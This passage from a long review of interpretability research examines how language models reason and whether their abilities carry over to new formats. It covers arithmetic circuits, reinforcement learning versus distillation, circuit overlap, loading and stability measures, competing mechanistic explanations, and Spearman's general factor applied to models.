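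The researchers found these heads using only ten correct and ten wrong predictions, but removing the heads also corrected many of 100 new errors and left 300 correct predictions largely intact. After the removal, 14 of the 15 most important heads were the same as in ordinary correct predictions, so the model appears to have returned to its usual method.

The harmful heads also recur across tasks. Li and colleagues picked eight of these heads in Qwen2.5 and trained a small network to choose which to switch off whenever the model seemed uncertain. Average accuracy on the seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 48.5%, with gains even on the two tasks left out of the network's training. When they supplied the exact location of each error, accuracy reached 61.3%. That accuracy is not achievable in practice, but it suggests that the right next step was often available in the model and a competing signal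 overrode it.

All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none used the long, backtracking reasoning that newer models produce. Qwen3-8B got 98.8% on the 50-event coin task even with long reasoning turned off, so training can change how long a chain of reasoning can get before it breaks.

### What reasoning training changes

Developers train many reasoning models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several attempts at a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. Another method, *distillation*, trains a model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether this later training brings out abilities a model already has or creates new behaviour.

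Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to rebuild reasoning models from the *base models* they started as. For nine such pairs, they sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and found a vector for each kind that pushes the base model towards that behaviour. In the hybrid, the base model writes the text, and when the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determines which vector to add.

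The table shows accuracy on a set of competition maths problems for three reasoning models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

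On three maths benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, but its detailed results average 11% only if QwQ is included, and about 8% for the four purely distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

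The controls suggest that both the timing of the steering and the choice of vector matter. In two of the pairs, adding a random vector from the set instead of the chosen one cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. In the hybrids that did well, steering was applied to only 5% to 12% of tokens, too few to determine the answers word by word.

But the hybrid relies on the full reasoning model, which runs beside the base model and makes the choices. The researchers also fitted the vectors to the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors may contain some of what training added. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results for distillation could also mean that their method failed to find the right vectors.

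*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction taken from a base model's activations made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but did not have this effect in the base model. The representation existed before finetuning, but its connection to backtracking was new, which complicates the idea that base models can already reason in this way. Finetuning created a new mechanism if "mechanism" means the whole path from representation to behaviour, but not if it means only the representation.

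Some apparent gains in reasoning are gains in formatting. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked the features of a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training. The features that grew the most were those for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Adding them to the untrained model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, about as high as training had (17.5%). However, this score counted only answers in the required format. Longer training did improve the answers themselves, raising the score from 30.0% to 40.8% when format was ignored.

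Du and colleagues also took 29 problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The model from before that training solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning selects and improves reasoning patterns from earlier training, and found no new ones.

The best counter-evidence comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings one rule at a time, so they knew exactly what it had seen. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward only the final answer, within a limit of 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

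Before this training, the model solved none of 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterward, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned and reused valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". These shortcuts appeared only if earlier training had contained runs of consecutive reductions, so the model built them from what it had already learned.

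The result also held when Qwen3-4B simplified logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve in a single step, with 16 attempts at each. The original model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied one kind of shortcut in seven of nine cases, though training had never required it.

The token limit exaggerates the contrast, since the untrained models might have solved more of these problems with room to write every step. Still, a shortcut that replaces several written steps with one is a new rule, not just better timing. Abdulsalam and colleagues studied the written steps rather than the network's internals, so nobody knows what changed inside the network to produce the shortcut. Overall, the evidence suggests that short reinforcement learning on small models mainly improves selection,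 and that long training may produce new procedures when it rewards them.

### What a search inside one pass would find

If a general procedure exists only across repeated steps of the model writing text and reading it back, researchers who search within one forward pass may find only its parts. For column addition, these would be a table of one-digit sums and some attention heads that fetch digits. A researcher could accurately describe these parts as a bag of heuristics and still be wrong to conclude that the model can't add arbitrarily long numbers.

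*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on noughts and crosses neither added nor removed information about concepts in small models, but changed which features dominate. The measurements came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they would have missed a circuit that formed during the written reasoning, as the paper acknowledges.

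Finding out how a model reached an answer requires examining its internals, because the answer may not depend on the steps it wrote. GPT-4 often decoded words correctly after writing the wrong letters. In Nadgir and colleagues' model that only named operations, 16.6% of the correct answers followed a wrong derivation.

However, some part of the network still has to choose the next step, such as moving to the tens column after reading "2, carry 1". Because the weights stay the same from token to token, that choice must be made within forward passes, where researchers can look for the mechanism. The errors Li and colleagues found in locating the next item, and Venhoff and colleagues' results on when to use each behaviour, both suggest that much of the difference between weak and strong reasoning lies in choosing the next step.

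Choosing the next step is easy in column addition, where "move one column left" covers almost every step, but it may be the main difficulty in an unfamiliar problem. A model could choose with one flexible mechanism, similar to the subroutine selectors that researchers have looked for in short tasks, or with thousands of narrow rules about what kind of line usually follows another. Either could produce long, correct solutions, and none of these experiments distinguishes between them.

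## Predicting from circuits whether an ability will carry over

To study generality, researchers can take a circuit they have found for one kind of problem and measure how widely the model uses it. They can then test whether the model is more likely to answer correctly when it uses the same parts on a problem in a new form. This approach doesn't require finding a mechanism that handles every kind of problem.

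*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats. The formats were digits ("44 + 22 =") and words in English ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish and Italian. The models came from six families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each problem contained two or three numbers of two or three digits, and each prompt included one worked example.

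Median accuracy was 87.4% when the numbers were written in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish words and 6.8% in Italian words. A person who can add and knows the number words would find the problems hardly any harder in words than in digits.

### Overlap and loading

To compare the formats, de Varda and colleagues first found the neurons each model used for each format. They paired every problem with a version that had plus and minus swapped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and scored the neurons by attribution patching.

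Researchers usually score neurons by how much they favour the right answer. In Italian, where the models were mostly wrong, this method would pick out neurons that could have produced the right answer instead of those that produced the actual answer. De Varda and colleagues therefore used each model's own answers. If a model answered 44 + 22 with 64 and 44 − 22 with 24, they looked for the neurons that made it favour 64 over 24.

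They averaged the scores over all the digit problems and took the top 1% of neurons as the *numeric circuit*. They scored only MLP neurons at the last position of the prompt, so the circuit contains no attention heads.

The first measure is the overlap between the numeric circuit and the top 1% of neurons for another format. An overlap of 0.14, for example, means the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons.

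Overlap describes a whole format, while the second measure, *loading*, describes a single problem. It is the sum of the scores that the numeric circuit's neurons get on that problem. In this invented example, the numeric circuit has only three neurons:

| Neuron | In the numeric circuit | Score on "forty-four plus twenty-two" | Score on "ninety-one minus thirty-eight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
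| B | Yes | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| C | Yes | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| D | No | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Loading (A + B + C) | | 0.45 | 0.01 |

The model's answer to the first problem depends mostly on neurons it also uses for digits. Its answer to the second depends on neuron D, which isn't part of the numeric circuit, so the loading is close to zero.

### How well the measures predict accuracy

The table shows the average overlap with the numeric circuit and two correlations. The first is between overlap and accuracy across the 13 models. The second is between loading and correctness across problems within each model, and the table gives its median across models.

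| Format | Overlap | Correlation across models | Correlation across problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit shares far more with the numeric one than expected by chance. English had the highest overlap and the highest accuracy. But this comparison covers only three languages, and the models' training data presumably contained much more English than Italian, which could raise both overlap and accuracy for English.

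The correlation of 0.75 across models is more informative, though generally stronger models might have both higher overlap and higher accuracy. With 13 models, it is hard to tell whether this explains the correlation.

The results for single problems are the best evidence because they compare problems within one model and one language. Loading was significantly higher on correctly solved problems in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The correlation of 0.38 is modest and accounts for about 14% of the variation in correctness. Easy problems might also load more strongly for one reason and be solved correctly more often for another.

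De Varda and colleagues also checked the result with real interventions. They ran each model on the swapped version of a problem, restored the numeric circuit's activity from the original, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. It moved further on problems the model solved than on those it failed in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and the difference was significant in 32. The correlation was much weaker with random neurons. Loading therefore isn't just an artefact of the approximation in attribution patching.

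Simpler measures might predict correctness just as well, so the researchers compared loading with two probes and two measures of confidence in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest competitor was *answer entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens just before it answers. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness each measure accounted for when all five were in one statistical model:

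| Format | Loading | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy was about as good as loading in English and clearly better in the other two languages. It also needs less compute, since it takes one forward pass, while loading takes two forward passes and a backward pass. Loading still added some information in all three languages.

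Loading did at least as well as both probes, although the researchers had trained the probes on 2,000 digit problems labelled as correct or incorrect. However, none of the training problems were written in words. A probe trained on labelled Italian problems might do much better, but labelling them would require an answer key.

### An unused circuit and a used one

Accuracy was close to zero when loading was low. It was higher when loading was high, but the models still often failed. An evaluator could therefore be fairly confident that a model will fail a problem if it doesn't use its numeric circuit, but much less confident that it will succeed if it does.

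This makes sense if adding is only one of the steps. To solve "quarantaquattro più ventidue", a model also has to recognise the number words and turn the result into an answer. Similarly, on calendar questions, Llama-3.1-8B often computed the right sum but then failed to convert it to a month.

However, part of the asymmetry comes from how often the models fail. Someone who predicted that the median model would get every Italian problem wrong would be right 93% of the time without looking inside it. De Varda and colleagues found similar correlations in Llama-3.1-8B on samples where 80% of the answers were right, so loading can reflect more than a high failure rate. But the finding that low loading almost guarantees failure comes from samples where failures were common.

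The measure also depends on which problems the reference circuit is built from. In the same model, a circuit built from 1,600 digit problems the model had solved gave correlations with correctness of 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian. With a circuit built from 400 digit problems the model had got wrong, the correlations were −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10. The smaller sample may account for some of the difference.

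Digits are not essential, though. When the researchers used samples in which 80% of the model's answers were right in every format, each format's circuit predicted correctness in every other format, with correlations of at least 0.26. The main requirement seems to be a set of problems that the model mostly solves.

### Symbols, word problems and code

Earlier work had used arithmetic problems written in symbols to find heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B. Naganna and colleagues asked whether the model uses the same neurons when a problem appears as a story or as Python code. They tested Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models on all four arithmetic operations.

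For each format and operation, the researchers used 200 problems that the model solved, half to find the important neurons and half to test them. They used attribution patching to narrow each layer to 2,000 candidate neurons, then activation patching to rank these more accurately. The three formats' circuits overlapped most when the researchers kept about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when they kept more. The neurons with the largest effects were therefore the most likely to serve all three formats.

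They then fixed all the MLP neurons in the later layers at their averages, except for those that all three formats shared. For addition and subtraction, about 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to bring faithfulness close to that of the full model. Removing only the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. These tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so they show that the formats share neurons in the later layers, but not that they share a complete circuit from question to answer.

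One experiment used problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, copying from code or word problems into the symbolic format corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

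Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from using a different circuit. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the copied activity probably contains the answer. They copied this activity at the last position of the prompt, from the layers where the answer forms. Many of the shared neurons also respond to properties of the result, such as its last digit. Copying their activity could therefore correct a failed run, whatever went wrong earlier. The experiment does show that the later layers can use these neurons' output in either format.

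This study agrees with de Varda and colleagues' finding that a model which succeeds in a new format tends to use neurons it also uses in the old one. Naganna and colleagues' finding of extensive sharing doesn't conflict with the low overlap of 0.145 between digits and English words, because they used only problems that the models solved, while de Varda and colleagues included the many failures. The numbers also probably looked more alike in Naganna and colleagues' formats, since they chose models that represent every number up to 999 as one token.

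The studies differ more in how they explain failure. One attributes it to the numeric circuit contributing little to the answer, and the other to the shared circuit having the wrong activity. Both explanations could fit the same failure. If the early layers represent "quarantaquattro" incorrectly, the later neurons might receive no useful input and so contribute little.

Even variants of the same task may not share a circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of such variants in three models. A circuit found on one variant was faithful to the other in fewer than half of the pairs. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, all three models had pairs in which neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other. An evaluator who takes a reference circuit from one wording may therefore get a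 different result with another.

### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed measuring how much a model's circuit changes across a task, rather than comparing everything with one reference circuit. The idea is that a model with one procedure for addition should use it for both long and short numbers. A model that needs a different procedure for each length will eventually be given numbers of a length for which it has no procedure.

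Sun starts by dividing a task into subtasks, such as adding a two-digit number to a six-digit one. For each subtask, every connection between two parts of the model gets a score:

score = average of (error without the connection − error of the full model)

He calls the full set of scores a *soft circuit*, because no cut-off separates the connections that belong from those that don't. To compare two subtasks, he ranks the connections by their scores on each subtask and computes the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical. *Circuit stability* is the average correlation over pairs of subtasks. If the task can be divided into subtasks in several ways, circuit stability is the lowest of the averages for those divisions.

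He applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B. Each number had one to eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. When he linked subtasks whose correlation was at least 0.6, they formed about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were mostly in one group, those with a longer second number in another, and those with equally long numbers in a third.

From this, Sun expected that swapping the two numbers would change the model's accuracy, although it doesn't change the sum. The model solved 70% of problems when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but only 47% in the reverse order. In the equal-length group, accuracy was 48% for two seven-digit numbers and 22% for two eight-digit numbers, compared with only 7% for a seven-digit number plus an eight-digit one. The total number of digits can't explain this, because the problems with two eight-digit numbers have the most digits.

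The number of groups depends on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks were in one group, and near 1, almost every subtask was in its own group. So the model's circuits for different lengths are partly similar. Sun used the same 64 subtasks for the circuits and the accuracy scores, so the result is more an association than a forecast for lengths he had not examined.

Within a group, Sun suggests that the model reuses the parts that add single digits, so its errors build up as the numbers get longer. A curve based on this idea fitted the accuracy scores with an R² above 0.99, but it had three adjustable values and only a few points to fit. The scores don't match the idea closely. If the model got each column right 95% of the time, its accuracy on single digits, it would solve about 66% of sums of two eight-digit numbers, but it solved 22%. The decline in accuracy also sped up as the numbers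 got longer, whereas independent errors in each column would make it slow down.

A second test used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions such as "not (True)". In expressions whose only operator is "not", extra brackets never change the result, so a model that had learned how brackets work should use much the same circuit with and without them. Phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits, and adding brackets reduced its performance by 40%.

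In expressions that also contain "and" or "or", brackets can change the result. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits with and without brackets, but here its performance hardly changed. Whether a change of circuit is a bad sign therefore depends on whether the problem requires one. An evaluator must know this in advance, which is easy for brackets but much harder for a task with no agreed rules.

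Sun also found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B had more stable circuits and higher accuracy when they wrote out their reasoning about whether statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" made sense. This evidence is weaker because he divided the statements at random, so, as he notes, his measure of stability partly reflects how much the estimated circuit varies between samples of the same kind of problem.

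### Checking the computation itself

A model can use the same neurons for different computations in two formats, so a stronger test would check whether it still computes the intermediate result that the task needs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this kind of check to predict errors on five tasks, none of which tested addition.

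One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits, such as whether $5 is between $2 and $8. Earlier research had proposed that a model solves this by checking the price against each limit, and had found directions in its activity that carry the results of these checks. Huang and colleagues used those directions to predict whether the model would answer an altered prompt correctly, such as one with a lira sign. They copied the altered prompt's activity along those directions into the model's runs on ordinary prompts it had solved. If the altered prompt had produced a clear result for a limit, the model should now answer the ordinary prompts as that result implies.

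They measured how often each method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Checking the intermediate results was the best method on eight of the ten kinds of altered prompt. When they replaced the names in the name-completion task with names from another language, this method scored 0.997, versus 0.767 for the best measure based on the model's confidence.

This is better evidence of a shared computation than overlap is, but it requires much more knowledge, since researchers must already have a good account of how the model solves the task. For a broad multiple-choice exam covering subjects such as law and algebra, they could use only the shared mechanism for choosing an option. On unaltered questions, predictions based on that mechanism scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for predictions based on confidence.

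A measure can also predict behaviour without identifying what causes it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. In the training data, a model could succeed either by checking that the brackets were properly nested or by counting opening and closing brackets. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested them on strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

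Models with attention heads that tracked nesting errors in ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. But switching off some of these heads showed that they made the models less likely to follow the rule, so their presence helped predict how a model would generalise without being the cause.

A few models instead judged the new strings by their first symbol. They could not have been relying on this heuristic for familiar strings, where it gives many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the models suppressed it only on familiar data. If so, a circuit that explains a model's success on familiar problems may leave out the heuristic the model uses on new ones.

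### What an evaluator could do with these measures

Overlap and loading would be most useful when a model does well in one format and badly in another, and the evaluator has no answer key for the second. De Varda and colleagues suggest programming languages as an example, since models write better code in Python than in less common languages such as OCaml. An evaluator could find a circuit for Python and check by hand the OCaml programs on which the model uses it least. Nobody has shown that this works for code, and answer entropy might serve the same purpose with less computation. It would be sensible to combine entropy with loading, since loading added some information in all three languages.

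The evaluator can't always guess which format a model handles best. In Naganna and colleagues' tests of multiplication, the smallest Llama model solved 21% of problems written in ordinary symbols, 48% written as word problems and 73% written in Python. For that model, ordinary symbols would be a poor source for a reference circuit. Circuit-finding methods also often disagree about which parts matter, so repeating the measurement with a second method would be worthwhile.

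Low loading suggests that the model will answer a particular prompt wrongly, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. De Varda and colleagues gave the model one worked example, and with more examples or room to write out the steps, it might use its numeric circuit or another route. The method also can't reveal an ability that a model has never shown in any format, because the circuit has to be taken from a format in which the model succeeds.

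The evidence so far comes mostly from short arithmetic, logic and retrieval tasks. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, organised by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), is a harder test, now under way, that uses olympiad mathematics. Entrants are given a problem that a model has solved and use the model's internal activity or outputs to predict whether it would also solve altered versions. In early trials with one model, where chance was 50%, a probe reached 58%, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty reached 69%, with a margin of about 10. The organisers plan to publish the final results on 1 December 2026.

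## Whether a single general capability could be located

The experiments described so far suggest a sceptical argument about general capability:

1. If a model had a single general capability, specific parts of the model would produce it, and many different tasks would depend on those parts.
2. Even addition depends on many narrow parts.
3. An ability that depends on many narrow parts has no single mechanism, and broader abilities are unlikely to be more unified than addition.
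4. Researchers therefore have no single general capability to find.

The argument has some support from Han and colleagues' study, in which unrelated tasks used mostly different neurons, and disrupting the neurons for formal reasoning did little damage in other domains. But it depends on two unreliable inferences, from different neurons to different mechanisms and from different mechanisms to different abilities.

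### Sharing parts and sharing a method

Under Premise 1, shared parts are the sign of a general capability. This sign is unreliable because a search can return the same circuit for two tasks that the model solves in different ways.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this with two tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was addition. In the other, the model was told which object was in which box and had to name the object in one of them. The researchers searched for a circuit on each task alone and then on an equal mixture of the two, each time keeping the 5% of connections with the highest scores.

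| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means the circuit did worse than the model with everything ablated. The single-task circuits hardly worked on each other's task, so the model apparently solves the two tasks differently. Yet the mixture produced one circuit that scored well on both. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, and 55% only in the one for boxes.

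A researcher who pooled many reasoning tasks and found one faithful circuit could likewise mistake a collection of separate mechanisms for a single general one. The researcher could guard against this by checking whether each task's own circuit also works on the other tasks.

The opposite error is possible too, because two networks can use the same method with different parts. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test for this that doesn't require anyone to say what the method is. They change parts of a model that have no effect on the task, which should leave its method intact. They then compare the model's internal representations with those of the changed copy and those of a second model. If the second model uses the same method, it should be the closer match about half the time. The score is

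congruity = 1 − |2f − 1|

where f is the share of comparisons in which the model's own copy is the closer match. If f is 0.5, the score is 1. If the copy always wins, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the test on models that judge whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and generated 100 models for each, with different architectures and weights. Models with the same method had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods, but 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

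They also applied the test to two tasks in one model, which is closer to what a search for a general capability needs. They compared GPT-2 naming a word's part of speech with GPT-2 predicting the next token of ordinary text. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for full stops and closing brackets, which depend mostly on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions.

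A similar comparison might reveal a reasoning method that uses different neurons for different tasks. But the score of 0.48 for ordinary text shows that the result would be hard to interpret, since two tasks in one model may look fairly similar whether or not they share a method. The test also assumes that the researchers have correctly identified which parts don't matter.

Generality could also come from a common format in which separate mechanisms exchange results, or from a procedure that the model carries out over multiple forward passes by writing steps and reading them back. Premise 1 is reasonable for a subroutine that many tasks use, such as the adder in Llama-3.1-8B. Failing to find such a subroutine would be weak evidence against other kinds of generality.

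### Many narrow parts and one procedure

Premise 2 is true of neurons, but it doesn't follow that addition has no single mechanism. In the small network that adds modulo 113, hundreds of neurons each follow one dial, and together they carry out the Clock algorithm. The inference in premise 3 would also imply that a pocket calculator has no adder, because each logic gate in its chip combines only a few bits.

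The same problem affects the *heuristics hypothesis*, the view that everything a neural network does comes from simple rules whose outputs feed into further rules. If a rule can be any simple function that a person could interpret, and there is no limit on the number of rules, then every computation fits this description, including column addition and a chess program's search. No experiment could then count against the claim that a model is "all heuristics".

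Defenders of the hypothesis accept that some versions of it are unfalsifiable, but they say its useful claim is that researchers can break a network's computation into rules that people can understand. Critics answer that understanding the pieces doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. Someone who knows what a logic gate does still couldn't tell what a computer was doing from a diagram of its billions of gates. Defenders respond that researchers could automate much of the work and would need to understand relatively few rules at once to explain any one answer.

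That response is plausible for one answer, but an evaluator wants to know about answers the model hasn't yet given. The rules that explain why the model wrote 158 may include none that it would use on a different problem.

The hypothesis can't exclude anything unless it limits the rules. Critics have proposed limits on how many earlier rules each rule can depend on, how much information can pass between rules, and how many different uses a rule can have. Defenders prefer to collect more evidence before choosing any limits.

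Another option is to measure how the number of rules grows with the range of inputs. Ten rules for last digits are enough for results of any size, but a range rule like the one for 150 to 180 covers only 31 numbers. Covering the results from 0 to 600 takes 20 such rules, and covering those from 0 to 6,000 takes 194. A model that depends on narrow range rules should fail on larger numbers unless it learned many more rules in training. A model with a general algorithm shouldn't need more rules as the numbers grow. This version of the claim is worth testing because it could turn out to be false.

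The existing evidence is also biased toward heuristics, because simple rules are easier to find than complicated structures. Researchers would report many heuristics even if a network contained both kinds of mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues' search through single neurons is one example of a method with this bias.

### When several explanations fit

Even when researchers agree on the level of description, several explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network could compute XOR in several ways, including these:

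(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate results. An explanation of the network should include which intermediate results it computes and where it computes them.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them, as most studies of language models do. They found 85 different circuits, each of which solved the task perfectly on its own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to treat every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activity.

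They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and using activation patching to look for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate results. Both algorithms got a perfect score, and the search found 159 ways to match them to the network. In total, this one small network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

When the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models have far more neurons and learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from these experiments whether they would have more or fewer such explanations.

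XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added. Addition of two numbers up to 300 has about 90,000, and a wrong explanation could fail on any of them. Still, the disagreement between Li and Subramani's two methods suggests a similar problem in language models.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict what a system does and help people control it. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results.

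This comparison is less reassuring for evaluators. The two formulations agree about every experiment, but two explanations of a model may agree on every prompt tried so far and disagree on new ones, as the two rules for judging strings of brackets did. To predict performance on untested tasks, an evaluator needs to know which explanation is right, or at least that all the remaining ones make the same prediction.

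### Information that a model doesn't use

Interventions can rule out some explanations that seem convincing when researchers only read a model's internal state. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how language models continue sequences produced by a *hidden Markov model*. Here, a hidden state changes at random from one step to the next, and each state produces visible symbols with certain probabilities. The hidden state might be the weather in another city, and the symbols might be whether a friend there carried an umbrella each day. Predicting the next symbol well requires an estimate of the hidden state.

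Dai and colleagues compared two such processes in a small Qwen model. In one, the latest symbol was almost enough to identify the hidden state. In the other, the symbols were unreliable and the state changed slowly, so a good prediction required a longer history.

The researchers used probes to look for the intermediate results of several algorithms. The simplest algorithm was a *bigram* predictor, which uses only the latest symbol. With the probes, they could decode its prediction from the model's activity in both processes. They then replaced that part of the activity with activity from another sequence, to see whether the model's own prediction would change to match.

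The replacement had an effect when the latest symbol was nearly enough to predict the next one, but essentially none when the earlier history mattered, even though the bigram prediction was still easy to read in the model. A researcher who had used only probes would have wrongly concluded that the model was using the bigram prediction in those cases.

OLMo-2-1B, another small model, gave a more extreme result. The researchers could easily read the best possible estimate of the hidden state from its activity, but no intervention steered its predictions as expected, even when they replaced the whole residual stream at one position. The model also predicted the sequences poorly. It may have contained useful information without an effective way to use it, in which case locating that information would not locate an ability to predict the sequences.

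The study also shows how hard it can be to count algorithms. Across 12 models and 75 processes, no single algorithm always matched the models' predictions, which looks like evidence for several algorithms. But in the small Qwen model, an *n-gram* estimate, which combines several recent symbols (four in this case), had a strong effect in both of the processes described above. The bigram predictor is a special case of this estimate in which only the latest symbol has any weight. The model could therefore be switching between algorithms, or using one algorithm with weights that adapt to the sequence. Dai and colleagues favour an account based on n-grams, though they used only artificial sequences with a few symbols and looked only for quantities that a linear probe could read.

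### General ability without a general source

The sceptic's conclusion could be true even though the argument for it fails. A model might be good at many tasks without a single general mechanism, and its scores on those tasks might still be correlated. Psychologists have debated this possibility for more than a century.

In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains why. This factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Godfrey Thomson replied that the correlations don't require a general factor. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes his model, in which each test draws on many small elements of the mind, all equally likely to be drawn.

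Suppose there are N = 10,000 elements, which vary independently from person to person, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. One test uses a fraction p = 0.36 of them, or 3,600, and another uses q = 0.49, or 4,900. If both draw at random, they will share about pqN = 1,764 elements. The scores vary together only because of the shared elements, while each score's own variance grows with the number of elements it uses. So

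correlation ≈ pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq) = √0.1764 = 0.42

A correlation of 0.42 is substantial, yet no element has a special role, and none is responsible for general ability.

Spearman's theory can produce the same number. If a single factor explains the correlations, each test has a weight that measures how closely its scores follow the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their weights. Weights of √0.36 = 0.6 and √0.49 = 0.7 also give 0.42. The same is true for every pair in a larger set of tests, so we can't tell from the pattern of correlations which theory is right.

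*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that, on Thomson's account, the correlations would disappear if each test measured only one thing, but such tests seem impossible to make. It also describes a newer version by Kovacs and Conway, in which some processes are used in many kinds of test and others in only one. This version fits language models better. An attention head that fetches the relevant words might contribute to nearly every task, while a neuron for results between 150 and 180 contributes to very few.

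### Common factors in benchmark scores

Researchers have recently applied Spearman's methods to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. They usually find one large factor.

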